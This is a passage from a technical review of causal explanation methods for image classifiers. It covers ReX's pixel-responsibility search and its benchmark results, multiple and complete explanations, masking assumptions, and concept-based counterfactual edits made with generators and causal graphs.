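*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) presents an algorithm that computes responsibility exactly, in linear time, for simple formulas in which each variable appears only once. The rule for the toy bus, "3, or both 1 and 2", is such a formula. A neural network is not, so ReX approximates responsibility instead.

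### How ReX searches

ReX first estimates each pixel's responsibility and then builds a set from the most responsible pixels:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles. Chockler and colleagues call them superpixels, although they ignore the image's content, unlike the superpixels in LIME.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. Apart from the blank image and the whole image, there are 14.
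3. Give each rectangle a responsibility, choose a combination that kept the label, and split its rectangles into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while splitting the other, then swap them.
4. Stop when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
5. Repeat all of this from new random splits, 20 in total by default, and average the results.
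6. Start from a blank image and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

Suppose the first split of the toy bus follows the quadrants. Nine of the 14 combinations keep the label. By default, ReX continues with only the smallest of these, quadrant 3 alone, so this pass does not explore {1, 2}. Another split might cut through quadrant 3 and lead to a different result, which is why ReX averages over many splits. If the decisive pixels are in the middle of the image, all four rectangles may matter equally, which makes the split useless, and ReX then starts again with a different one.

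The number of runs is at most proportional to 2ˢnN, where s is the number of rectangles per split, n the number of pixels and N the number of initial splits. For a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, with s = 4 and N = 20, this product is about 16 million, but ReX uses far fewer runs in practice. In the ReX tutorial, ten initial splits of a ladybird photograph produced 1,106 masked images, of which 343 kept the label. The resulting explanation had 140 pixels, or 0.28% of the image.

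ReX saves this much work by assuming that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. A decisive pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones could break this assumption. Chockler and colleagues concede that this is possible, especially in images designed to fool a classifier, but report that they do not encounter it in practice. The last step guarantees that the classifier assigns the label to the final set, at least with the chosen masking value. The set may not be minimal, because ReX never tries removing pixels it has added.

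The published description of step 3 does not match the definition of responsibility. According to the text, a rectangle's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be masked, without losing the label, before masking this one loses it. Quadrant 1 of the toy bus becomes critical once quadrant 3 is masked, so k is 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for quadrant 2. But quadrant 3 also gets 1/2, because it becomes critical only after quadrant 1 or quadrant 2 is masked, whereas the definition gives it 1. (The pseudocode leaves out the condition that masking the rectangle must lose the label. Read literally, it gives all four quadrants the same value.)

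The values 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are correct under an older definition, which *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) used for a forerunner of ReX. The 2026 paper words this step almost identically, so the rule is probably left over from the earlier paper. The older definition measures how close a pixel is to being necessary, and the newer one measures how few other pixels it needs in order to be sufficient. The difference can affect the result, because if quadrants 1, 2 and 3 are tied, step 6 may reveal quadrant 1 and then quadrant 3 and return {1, 3}, which is not minimal. A worked example elsewhere in the 2026 paper gives 0.5 each to two rectangles that the label needs together, as the newer definition requires, whereas the printed rule would give each of them 1. The released tool may therefore follow the newer definition rather than the printed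 rule.

### ReX against eight other tools

In June 2026, Chockler and colleagues published a comparison of ReX with eight other tools on three networks (ResNet50, a ViT, and the more recent CNN ConvNeXt-Large). They used photographs from ImageNet, from VOC2012 and ECSSD, where people had outlined the objects, and from a set they call "Photobombing", made by covering parts of ImageNet photographs with patches. Three of the tools vary the gradient methods. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients, NoiseTunnel averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. LRP ran only on ResNet50.

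These are the results on ImageNet. "Size" is the average share of the image that the tool needed to restore the label, and "ins." is the insertion area relative to the model's score on the whole image.

| Tool | ResNet50 size | ResNet50 ins. | ViT size | ViT ins. | ConvNeXt size | ConvNeXt ins. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.82 |
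| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 6.2% | 0.81 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 39.0% | 0.53 | 11.2% | 0.77 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 38.7% | 0.56 | 13.9% | 0.71 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 47.1% | 0.48 | 34.1% | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 43.6% | 0.40 |

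An insertion area above 1 means the partly revealed images got higher scores, on average, than the whole photograph. This can happen because some pixels lower the label's score, and a good ranking reveals them last.

ReX found the smallest sets in all twelve combinations of network and image collection, but it had the best insertion score in only seven. LIME had the best score in the other five, which were all four collections with the ViT and Photobombing with ConvNeXt, where Grad-CAM also beat ReX. The abstract's claim that ReX outperforms the other black-box tools on standard measures is therefore too broad.

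The results for localisation are also mixed. On VOC2012, between 55% and 64% of the average ReX explanation was inside the human outline, depending on the network, and no other tool got above 37%. But on ECSSD, Grad-CAM did better than ReX with both CNNs, and LIME did slightly better with the ViT. ReX did best at avoiding the patches in Photobombing. With ResNet50, 97% of the average explanation was outside the patch, compared with 92% for the next best tool.

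ReX does best on size, which is also the measure that favours it most. The other tools produce rankings or scores, not pixel sets, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's final step to all of them, revealing pixels from the top of the ranking until the label returned. This is a reasonable way to compare rankings, but it tests the other tools on a task that only ReX was built for. LIME, for instance, gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so it cannot rank the pixels within one. All tools also ran with default settings, which may partly explain KernelSHAP's very poor results.

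ReX is not much slower than its competitors. It took about 4 seconds to produce a map and 6 to produce an explanation. LIME took about 4 seconds for a map and RISE about 10. Grad-CAM's map was almost instantaneous, but extracting a pixel set from it brought the total to about 4 seconds.

### More than one explanation for a label

The definition allows an image to have more than one explanation. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) show how large the number can get in theory, using a classifier that returns "green" if at least half of the pixels are green. If an image is entirely green, every set containing exactly half of its pixels is an explanation. A 4-pixel image has 6 such sets, and a 50-pixel image has more than 100 trillion.

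MultEx extends ReX to find out how often real images have several explanations. It places a small circular window on the responsibility map and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the classifier does not give the original label, MultEx widens the window, and if widening fails, it moves the window towards areas of higher responsibility. Once the classifier gives the original label, MultEx removes unnecessary pixels. It repeats the search from other starting points and keeps sets of pixels that do not overlap.

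For ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, MultEx found at least two separate explanations for 92% of the images, with a median of three. Overdetermined labels are therefore normal, at least for this network. But the proportion depends on the confidence required, and it fell to 48% when each explanation had to reach 90% of the classifier's confidence on the whole image.

Looking for several explanations can reveal errors that a single one would miss. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket", and two of the sets that MultEx found included part of the racket. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, and the classifier's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of the other two sets (about 0.23). A user who saw only one of the first two sets would have no reason to suspect a problem.

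Overdetermination is also central to a dispute about deletion curves. In 2021, Chockler, Kroening and Sun wrote that good explanations "require very little masking" before the label changes, which is the idea behind the deletion test. By 2026, Chockler and colleagues no longer accepted deletion as a measure of quality. They compare the starfish image, which has a deletion area of 0.32, with a photograph of a bison that has only one explanation and a deletion area of 0.1. In their view, a map can get a low deletion area on an image like the starfish only by suppressing information about all but one of the four sufficient regions.

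This last argument is doubtful. The fastest way to lose an overdetermined label is to remove a few crucial pixels from every region, and a map that shows all the regions could rank those pixels first. If we delete the quadrants of the toy bus in order of responsibility, we remove quadrant 3 and then quadrant 1 or 2, which loses the label as early as possible.

The comparison with the bison shows that deletion areas for different images are not comparable, but it can't explain why tools differ on the same images and the same network. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the average deletion area was 0.10 for GradientSHAP and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, but 0.34 for ReX and 0.41 for Grad-CAM. One possible reason is that gradient maps are often scattered. Masking thousands of scattered pixels may damage the whole image instead of removing the evidence for the label. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided scattered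 masks in RISE because such masks can produce erratic scores. If scattered masking explains the low deletion areas, they are not evidence that the gradient methods are better, but for a different reason than the one Chockler and colleagues give.

The insertion curve tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the label, and the deletion curve tests whether they are necessary. A method for finding sufficient sets may not do well on deletion.

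### Necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add definitions for the pixels required for a label. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label when the rest of the image stays visible. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and no strict subset of it is both.

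| Explanation | Test | Toy bus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | reveal the set in a blank image, and the label returns | {3} and {1, 2} |
| Necessary | mask the set in the whole image, and the label changes | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |
| Complete | both | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

The set {1, 2} is sufficient but not complete, because quadrant 3 keeps the label when quadrants 1 and 2 are masked. The complete explanations include {1, 3}, which Mothilal and colleagues' stricter definition also accepts. Kelly and Chockler offer complete explanations in addition to sufficient ones, so this does not reverse Chockler and Halpern's rejection of the stricter definition. The ReX documentation calls complete explanations "contrastive", a term other researchers use for the smallest change that would alter the label.

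ReX finds a complete explanation by going down its pixel ranking and building two images at once. It reveals each pixel in a blank image and masks the same pixel in the photograph. It stops when the network gives the original label to the first image and no longer gives it to the second. The second image's new label can show what the masked pixels contributed. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50's new label was "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network had used the masked area, the muzzle, to tell the two apart. However, the hole left by the masking may also have affected the label.

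Kelly and Chockler also take the classifier's confidence into account. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation received the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still the highest of the 1,000 classes. A complete explanation had a confidence of about 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph. Matching the original 0.6 required adding pixels that lowered the confidence, and the final set covered 82% of the image.

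### How much a very small set explains

The washbasin example shows that the smallest set may not be the best explanation, because it can restore the label while the classifier has little confidence in it. Across three networks and three image collections, Kelly and Chockler's sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average, but matching the classifier's original confidence took about 53%. The smaller sets therefore explain the top label but not the classifier's confidence in it. Requiring a minimum confidence, which ReX allows, reduces this problem but gives the user another setting to choose. That choice matters, as the fall from 92% to 48% in the MultEx experiment shows.

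People may also fail to recognise anything in so few pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compare the sizes of these sets across 15 classifiers. They mostly avoid the word "explanation" because, they write, it is not always obvious how well such sets would explain anything to a human. Kelly and Chockler reply that causal explanations do not have to be easier to interpret than other kinds. Networks learn whatever features reduce their errors, whether or not people can make sense of them, and the aim is to find out which pixels the network uses. Chockler and colleagues add that any pixels beyond a minimal set are extraneous.

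The reply is partly right, because a user should know if part of a pair of shorts gets the label "tennis racket", however odd it looks. But a minimal set is only one way to get the label, and the search favours whichever way needs the fewest pixels. In an overdetermined image, the classifier may rely on several larger regions at once, and the smallest set shows none of them.

### Independent pixels and a single masking value

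The assumption that pixels are causally independent is safe when masking ordinary image files, but it has exceptions. Chockler and Halpern describe a display in which switching on one pixel switches off another, and note that no current method accounts for such links. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening accept that independence may fail for tabular data and spectra. Chockler and colleagues make a similar exception for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties, such as "has wings", and then derive the label from them.

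A more serious concern is that a classifier may treat a masked image differently from an ordinary one. By default, ReX sets masked pixels to zero after preprocessing, which with the usual preprocessing gives them the average colour of the training images, not black. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every masked image is therefore out of distribution. They reply that classifiers still label these images sensibly, and that the sets ReX finds almost always lie inside the human outline or overlap it.

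This is weak evidence, because a set can overlap the outline with a single pixel, and on VOC2012 more than a third of the average ReX explanation was outside it. Even when a set lies entirely on the object, the grey around it might contribute to its label. The ReX tutorial says only that a masking value of zero "generally performs well enough for images", and users can choose another value. Kelly and Chockler's definitions also allow a second image to replace the masked pixels, but all their experiments use zero.

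Their leading example shows how much the background matters. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug is labeled "ladybug" on a blank background. Revealing at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt", yet the whole photograph is again labeled "ladybug". The ladybug pixels guarantee their label only when everything else is masked, so ReX's kind of sufficiency is weaker than it sounds. In the toy bus, by contrast, revealing quadrant 3 gives "bus" whatever else is visible.

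Kelly and Chockler define a stronger version, in which the set must keep the label against every background in a chosen collection. If the collection includes the blank background, each of these stronger sets contains an ordinary sufficient explanation, so they tend to be larger. (The paper's lemma states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) Chockler and Halpern suggest a graded test of the same kind, which pastes the cat's head onto other images and counts how many the classifier then labels "cat". Chockler and colleagues do not want to require the set to keep the label against all possible backgrounds, because they say this gives much less intuitive explanations. They cite the results of Anchors, a tool that works in a similar way. An ordinary sufficient explanation is still a true causal claim about the classifier, but a narrow one, since it covers only the blank background, which would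 rarely appear in use.

Using a single background causes particular trouble when the label means that something is absent. A tumour detector would presumably return "no tumour" for a blank scan. If so, the empty set is the only explanation of that label for every healthy patient. Chockler and Halpern argued in 2024 that Halpern's general definition, which considers many possible images, can handle such cases. Tumours look light on the scans they discuss, so one explanation of "no tumour" is a net of dark patches spaced too closely for even the smallest tumour to fit between them. This depends on knowing what tumours look like, and it would not work for "no cat" because cats come in many colours. They also note that a radiologist would instead point to the most suspicious region and describe what would have to look different for it to be a tumour. Masking cannot show that, since it only removes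 parts of an image.

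## The case for changing what the image shows

Some researchers explain a classifier by changing what the image shows and observing what happens to the output. For example, they add a tumour to a healthy scan or turn brown hair grey. They call what they change a concept, meaning something in the scene that a person can name. They think pixels are the wrong variables for a causal explanation.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give a philosophical argument for this view. They follow James Woodward, for whom an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, and a correlation between the two cannot capture this asymmetry. Changing a single pixel rarely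 affects a classifier's output. Changing a property that depends on many pixels, such as fluid in a lung or red feathers on a bird's wing, may affect it a lot, and doctors and birdwatchers already talk about images in terms of such properties.

Another argument is that the same pixels can carry several properties. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. The strokes that close the loops of an 8 also have a thickness and a slant. A heat map that highlights these strokes doesn't show whether the network relies on the closed loops, the thickness or the slant.

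### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

Here I is an image, f(I) is the class score, and g is the process that turns concepts into images. The first term is the average score if someone adds the concept to every image, and the second is the average if someone removes it from every image. All other concepts stay the same. The process g is part of the definition because pasting a stock picture of a car into a photograph is a different intervention from parking a car in the street before taking the photograph. The definition also assumes that a concept can change by itself, which is false if two concepts exclude each other.

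The earlier case of cars and bicycles, with invented numbers, shows how this differs from a correlation. Of 100 street photographs, 50 contain a bicycle. Cars appear in 45 of these 50 and in only 5 of the others, so the correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8. The classifier's score for "bicycle" is 0.9 if there is a bicycle and 0.1 if there isn't, whether or not there is a car.

| | Average score with a car | Average score without a car | Difference |
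| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs as taken | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| After adding a car to all, or removing cars from all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the original photographs, the average with a car is (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/50 = 0.82, because most photographs with cars also have bicycles. If an editor adds a car to all 100 photographs, half of them still have a bicycle and the average is 0.5. Removing every car gives the same average, so the causal concept effect of cars is zero.

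Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. They drew images of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green, so they could recolour any bar exactly. They then trained a small network to recognise the bar's orientation. In one data set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Recolouring the bars had no effect on the network's output (0.00), but its average scores for red and green bars differed by 0.21. TCAV, a popular method that looks for concepts in a network's activations, rated the importance of colour at 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the network did rely on colour to some extent. The true effect of recolouring was 0.58, but the difference in average scores and the TCAV score were both 1.00.

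### Generating the altered image

Such exact edits are rarely possible in photographs, so Goyal and colleagues approximate them with a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and another reconstructs the image from that list. Their VAE also takes the concept and the class as inputs. They draw a random list, use it to generate one image with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's scores for the two images.

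One test used photographs of bathrooms and showers, with the same object pasted into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The object's true effect on the "bathroom" score was 0.694. The VAE estimated it at 0.651, while the difference in the observed data was 0.841. When the VAE started from real photographs instead of random lists, its estimate was only 0.345, about half the true effect. This is a drawback because only the version that starts from real photographs can explain a particular image.

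Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The class itself should have a large estimated effect on its own score, and a meaningless label, assigned to images at random, should have none. On images of coloured digits, the estimated effect of a random label was 0.003. Failing either check is a clear sign of a problem with the estimate, though an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

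This approach needs images that people have labelled with the concept. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do without such labels. They train a VAE whose list of numbers has two parts, α and β, to maximise

$$\mathcal{C}(\alpha,Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}$$

The term D measures how closely the generated images resemble the data, C measures how strongly α influences the predicted class Y, and λ sets the balance between them. Influence here means information flow, which is how much setting α to a value reveals about Y. In the model, α has no causes and is independent of β, so setting α to a value reveals as much about Y as observing that value. Information flow therefore equals mutual information, a standard statistical quantity that is easier to compute. Training requires the classifier's probabilities and gradients but no other access to the network.

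For the 3s and 8s, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the label, while changing the β factors altered the slant or thickness without changing the label. With small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising an α factor clearly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomising a β factor hardly affected it. However, a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what α stands for, which is easy for handwritten digits but would be harder for photographs. The researchers also admit that the causal reading depends on their modelling choices, and that it may seem odd to explain one neural network with others that are just as hard to understand.

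More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To edit a photograph, they add some noise to it and steer the noise removal towards the desired change. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that a generator is needed because a direct search for the smallest change of pixels that flips a label will probably find an adversarial example, a faint pattern that people can't see but that fools the network. A good generator produces only realistic images, so a flip is more likely to come from a change that people can recognise.

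Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, has a concept bottleneck inside the generator. At every step, one layer predicts concepts such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy image, and the user can overwrite these predictions before the remaining layers use them. The method also recalculates a mask from gradients at each step. This mask confines the edit to the relevant part of the image and pulls the rest back towards the original.

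C-VCE was tested on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. It was compared with L-DVCE, a diffusion method that uses a separate classifier to steer the edit. C-VCE's edits produced the intended label 97.9% of the time, against 99.8% for L-DVCE, but changed the pixels 31% less on average. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

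The two methods differed most when used to add beards to women, a combination that hardly occurs in CelebA. L-DVCE's edits got the label "beard" in 75% of cases, although the results looked pasted on. C-VCE's edits got it in 1.3%, because the generator mostly left the faces unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the images remain plausible, but it is a serious weakness for explaining a classifier. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beards to recognise men needs to show it a bearded woman. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) had already required a causal generator to be able to produce whatever an intervention calls for, however unlikely it is in the observed data.

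### Changing a property gradually

The causal concept effect is an average over many images, so opposite changes can cancel out. If adding glasses raises a score by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the effect is zero. The average also does not show whether glasses mattered in a particular photograph. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, therefore work with one image at a time and change it in small steps.

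They use a diffusion editor that follows written instructions, such as an instruction to darken a dog's fur. At each step of the noise removal, the editor estimates the noise e twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference by a factor s:

$$\bar e=e_{\text{without}}+s\,\bigl(e_{\text{with}}-e_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

Raising s from 1 to 15 gives a series of pictures in which the fur gets steadily darker. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier F on all n pictures and average the size of the change from step to step:

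$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl|\nabla_x F(I_x)\bigr|$$

where Iₓ is the picture at step x. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step. The small steps matter because an effect can reverse. Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might lean towards "old" while the hair is grey and return to "young" once it is white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss this.

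To test the score, they trained three networks to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks changed their label and the ordinary network did not. The scores for this dog differed much less clearly, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Over all the test photographs of dark cats, the biased networks' scores averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031, against 0.0015 for the ordinary one. The score is therefore more useful over many images than for a single image, which is what it was designed for. For a single image, the change of label is better evidence.

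Penzel and Denzler also test for statistical significance by shuffling the series 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffled series scores as high as the original. Darkening the background had a significant effect on all three networks, but no score was above 0.0006 and no label changed, so a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter.

Their comparison with attribution maps tested how well each method predicted whether an edit would change the label. For the two biased networks, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best attribution method was right 68% and 67% of the time. But the test favours their score, because they compute it from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, which already show whether the label changed.

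### When the edit changes too much

A generator may alter more than the user intended. Suppose adding grey hair to a face also adds wrinkles, because the two usually go together in the generator's training data. If the classifier's label then changes from "young" to "old", the wrinkles may be the reason. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes such unintended changes as a common result of spurious correlations.

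Strong guidance makes the problem worse. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that raising the factor s strengthens not only the requested change but also attributes that should have stayed the same, an effect it calls attribute amplification. This happens even when the method includes a causal graph. Penzel and Denzler's series depends on raising s, so part of a high score could come from amplification. The paper's method sorts the attributes by causal role and guides each group separately, which greatly reduces the problem without retraining the generator.

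Penzel and Denzler reply that the edits are visible, so users can inspect the pictures and discard the bad ones. They include examples of failed edits. Inspection will catch an extra pair of glasses, but probably not a slight change in skin texture that a network might respond to.

Many interventions don't need a generator, as two examples from Penzel and Denzler show. In a well-known archive of skin photographs, colourful patches appear next to harmless moles, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler pasted such patches into photographs of melanomas. For a ResNet18, a small CNN, the score was 0.0053 after training on data with patches and 0.0006 after training on data without them. The average output of the network trained with patches switched from "melanoma" to "healthy" as the patch appeared. In the other example, they rotated a toy elephant, a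 giraffe and a stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was best at matching the toys with the right animal from the side, and worst from the front or back. These images avoid the risk that a generator changed something else, but few properties are as easy to control as the angle of a toy.

### Explaining "no tumour" without a generator

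Masking explains the label "no tumour" poorly because no part of the scan is decisive. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) note in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* that a doctor could describe the tumour features missing from the scan, but that existing explanation tools could not.

A group that included some of the developers of ReX later turned to counterfactual images to deal with this. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, look for a small change that would make the classifier report a tumour. They object to generators because these explain one black box with another: if a generated scan gets the label "tumour", it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects the classifier and how much the generator's habits. Their method uses only the classifier and a set of scans that it has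 labelled as showing tumours:

1. Among those scans, find the one most similar to the healthy-looking scan.
2. Take the explanation that ReX has already computed for it, which is a minimal sufficient pixel set or a complete explanation, and list the pixel values it contains.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-looking scan, at the centre of that explanation. A doctor can also choose the place.
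4. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Continue until the label changes or the scan differs too much from the original. In the second case, try again with a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the edges of the changed area.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy, rightly or wrongly. They counted a success only if the label changed and the image stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure designed to match how different two images look to people, and on 67% of the skin photographs at a distance of 0.48. At small distances it did better than a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), an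 older type of generator. The GAN changed most labels by turning all the scans into nearly the same picture. When larger changes to the skin photographs were allowed, both generators had higher success rates than the method.

The approach is most useful when the classifier is wrong. One scan shows a tumour that the classifier missed, and a faint change to a small rectangle of the image was enough for it to report one. A doctor could also place the rectangle over a particular structure and see whether a change there has the same effect.

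Kelly and colleagues overstate their case when they describe every change as traceable to causal evidence. ReX establishes that certain pixels, in a certain arrangement, are enough for the label "tumour" on a blank background. The method keeps the values of those pixels but not their arrangement, so what it adds to the healthy scan need not look like a tumour. None of the methods in their comparison moves the same rectangle towards arbitrary values, which would have shown whether the explanations contribute anything. It is still true that this change to the rectangle changes the label, because the classifier has been run on the result. Kelly and colleagues want to expose a classifier that calls a scan diseased after a change no doctor would recognise as disease, and they don't aim for medical realism. They have not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

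### Should an older face have greyer hair?

Goyal and colleagues change one concept and keep the rest fixed. But people often go grey as they age, so an edit that makes a face older and keeps its brown hair may not show what that person would look like. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also changes the concepts affected by the edit. It combines the classifier with a causal graph, which records which concepts affect which others, and a generator, which makes an image from the concepts and the details they don't capture. For a classifier that labels CelebA faces as young or old, the graph includes arrows from age to grey hair and to glasses.

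They measure importance by the probability of sufficiency:

$$P\bigl(\hat y_{do(z=z')}=\hat y'\mid x,\hat y\bigr)$$

This is the probability that image x, which actually got the label ŷ, would have got the label ŷ′ if concept z had had the value z′. "Sufficient" here means enough to change the label, whereas a sufficient pixel set is enough to keep it. The result is a probability because the consequences are uncertain, since not everyone goes grey. Averaged over test images that the classifier had labelled young, the results were:

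| Change to the person | Probability that the label becomes "old" |
| --- | --- |
| Grey hair | 0.318 |
| Glasses | 0.002 |
| No make-up | 0.000 |
| Older, with the consequences in the graph | 0.972 |

Grey hair had a much larger effect for men (0.580) than for women (0.181), which could be a reason to check for bias. Bjøru and colleagues warn that the grey-haired images were of poorer quality than the others, which may have contributed to the result.

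In one photograph of a woman, the classifier still labelled her young when the generator made her older without adding grey hair or glasses. It labelled her old when the generator also added either or both. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 0 if only her age changes. If ageing can also change her hair and glasses, as in the causal graph, the probability is 0.121, which is the chance that ageing would have given her at least one of the two.

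That number depends as much on the celebrities in the data as on the classifier. In the model that Bjøru and colleagues fitted to CelebA, about 77% of people never go grey. They acknowledge that a model of the general population would look different, and such a model would give a different answer for the same photograph and classifier. Over the whole test set, however, including the consequences hardly changed the probability, which was 0.972 with them and 0.966 without them.

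Bjøru and colleagues defend including the consequences of changing a concept because the direct effect depends on which other concepts are listed. If age is the only concept listed, its whole effect on the image counts as direct. If every visible sign of ageing is also listed, changing age while holding the rest fixed changes nothing, so the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in both cases. This is a good reason not to report the direct effect of age by itself, but the total effect isn't the right answer to every question. One should change only the hair colour to find out whether a classifier relies on it, but change everything that ageing changes to find out how the classifier would label the same woman thirty years later.

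Answering the second question requires a correct causal graph, and there is no simple way to get one. Bjøru and colleagues derived theirs from the data, using a large language model to choose the direction of the arrows. Age and gender are associated in CelebA, but they made the two independent because they considered the association an accident of how the photographs were collected. In a second graph, for a classifier of attractiveness, an arrow runs from gender to smiling, which they accept as shorthand for social expectations. Other researchers might reasonably have drawn both graphs differently. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) proves that its method generates valid counterfactual images, but the proof assumes that the graph determines the equations and that the trained networks have learned them perfectly.

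Even a correct graph doesn't guarantee an exact answer, because many sets of equations can fit the same graph and data. Bjøru and colleagues therefore compute the range of answers these sets allow. For the photograph of the woman, the range was narrow, from 0.121 to 0.138. They warn that for rare combinations of concepts the range can extend from 0 to 1, so that two models that fit the data equally well give opposite explanations. The calculation also assumes that the graph's arrows are correct, so it can't reveal a wrong one. But many questions don't depend on the arrows. For example, grey hair doesn't affect any other concept in the graph, so the figure of 0.318 depends only on the generator and the classifier.

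### Concepts nobody listed

A classifier may rely on something that isn't on the list of concepts. Few people would have thought to test whether a tennis player's shorts can produce the label "tennis racket", but masking revealed this without anyone having to propose it. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that their method can only examine properties that a user suggests.

Omitting a concept can also distort the results for the listed ones. If an unlisted property usually accompanies a listed one, the generator may learn to change both when it should change only the listed one. Bjøru and colleagues' framework rules this out by assuming that the listed concepts are independent of everything else in the image. In their experiments, they chose a few of CelebA's 40 attributes, mainly those that correlated most with the label, and treated the others as leftover details. Those other attributes were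 probably not all independent of the chosen ones.

Sani and colleagues' method allows from the start for concepts missing from the list. It needs the classifier's predictions and images that people have labelled with concepts, but no edited images. An algorithm links every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two are independent once other variables are taken into account. The pattern of the remaining links determines what the algorithm can conclude about each concept. An arrow from a concept to the prediction means the concept is a cause. A two-headed arrow means both depend on something unlisted. A third symbol means the data aren't enough to tell whether the concept is a cause. Sani and colleagues apply the method to classifying birds and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

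The method can reveal that something is missing from the list, but not what. In return, it gives up the ability to change the input and run the program again, which is the main advantage of explaining a program instead of the world. Its conclusions rest on observed data and on the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link. Bjøru and colleagues suggest extending the list another way, by looking for concepts in the classifier's activations. This would depend less on what people expect the classifier to use, but it requires white-box access.

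## The case for intervening inside the network

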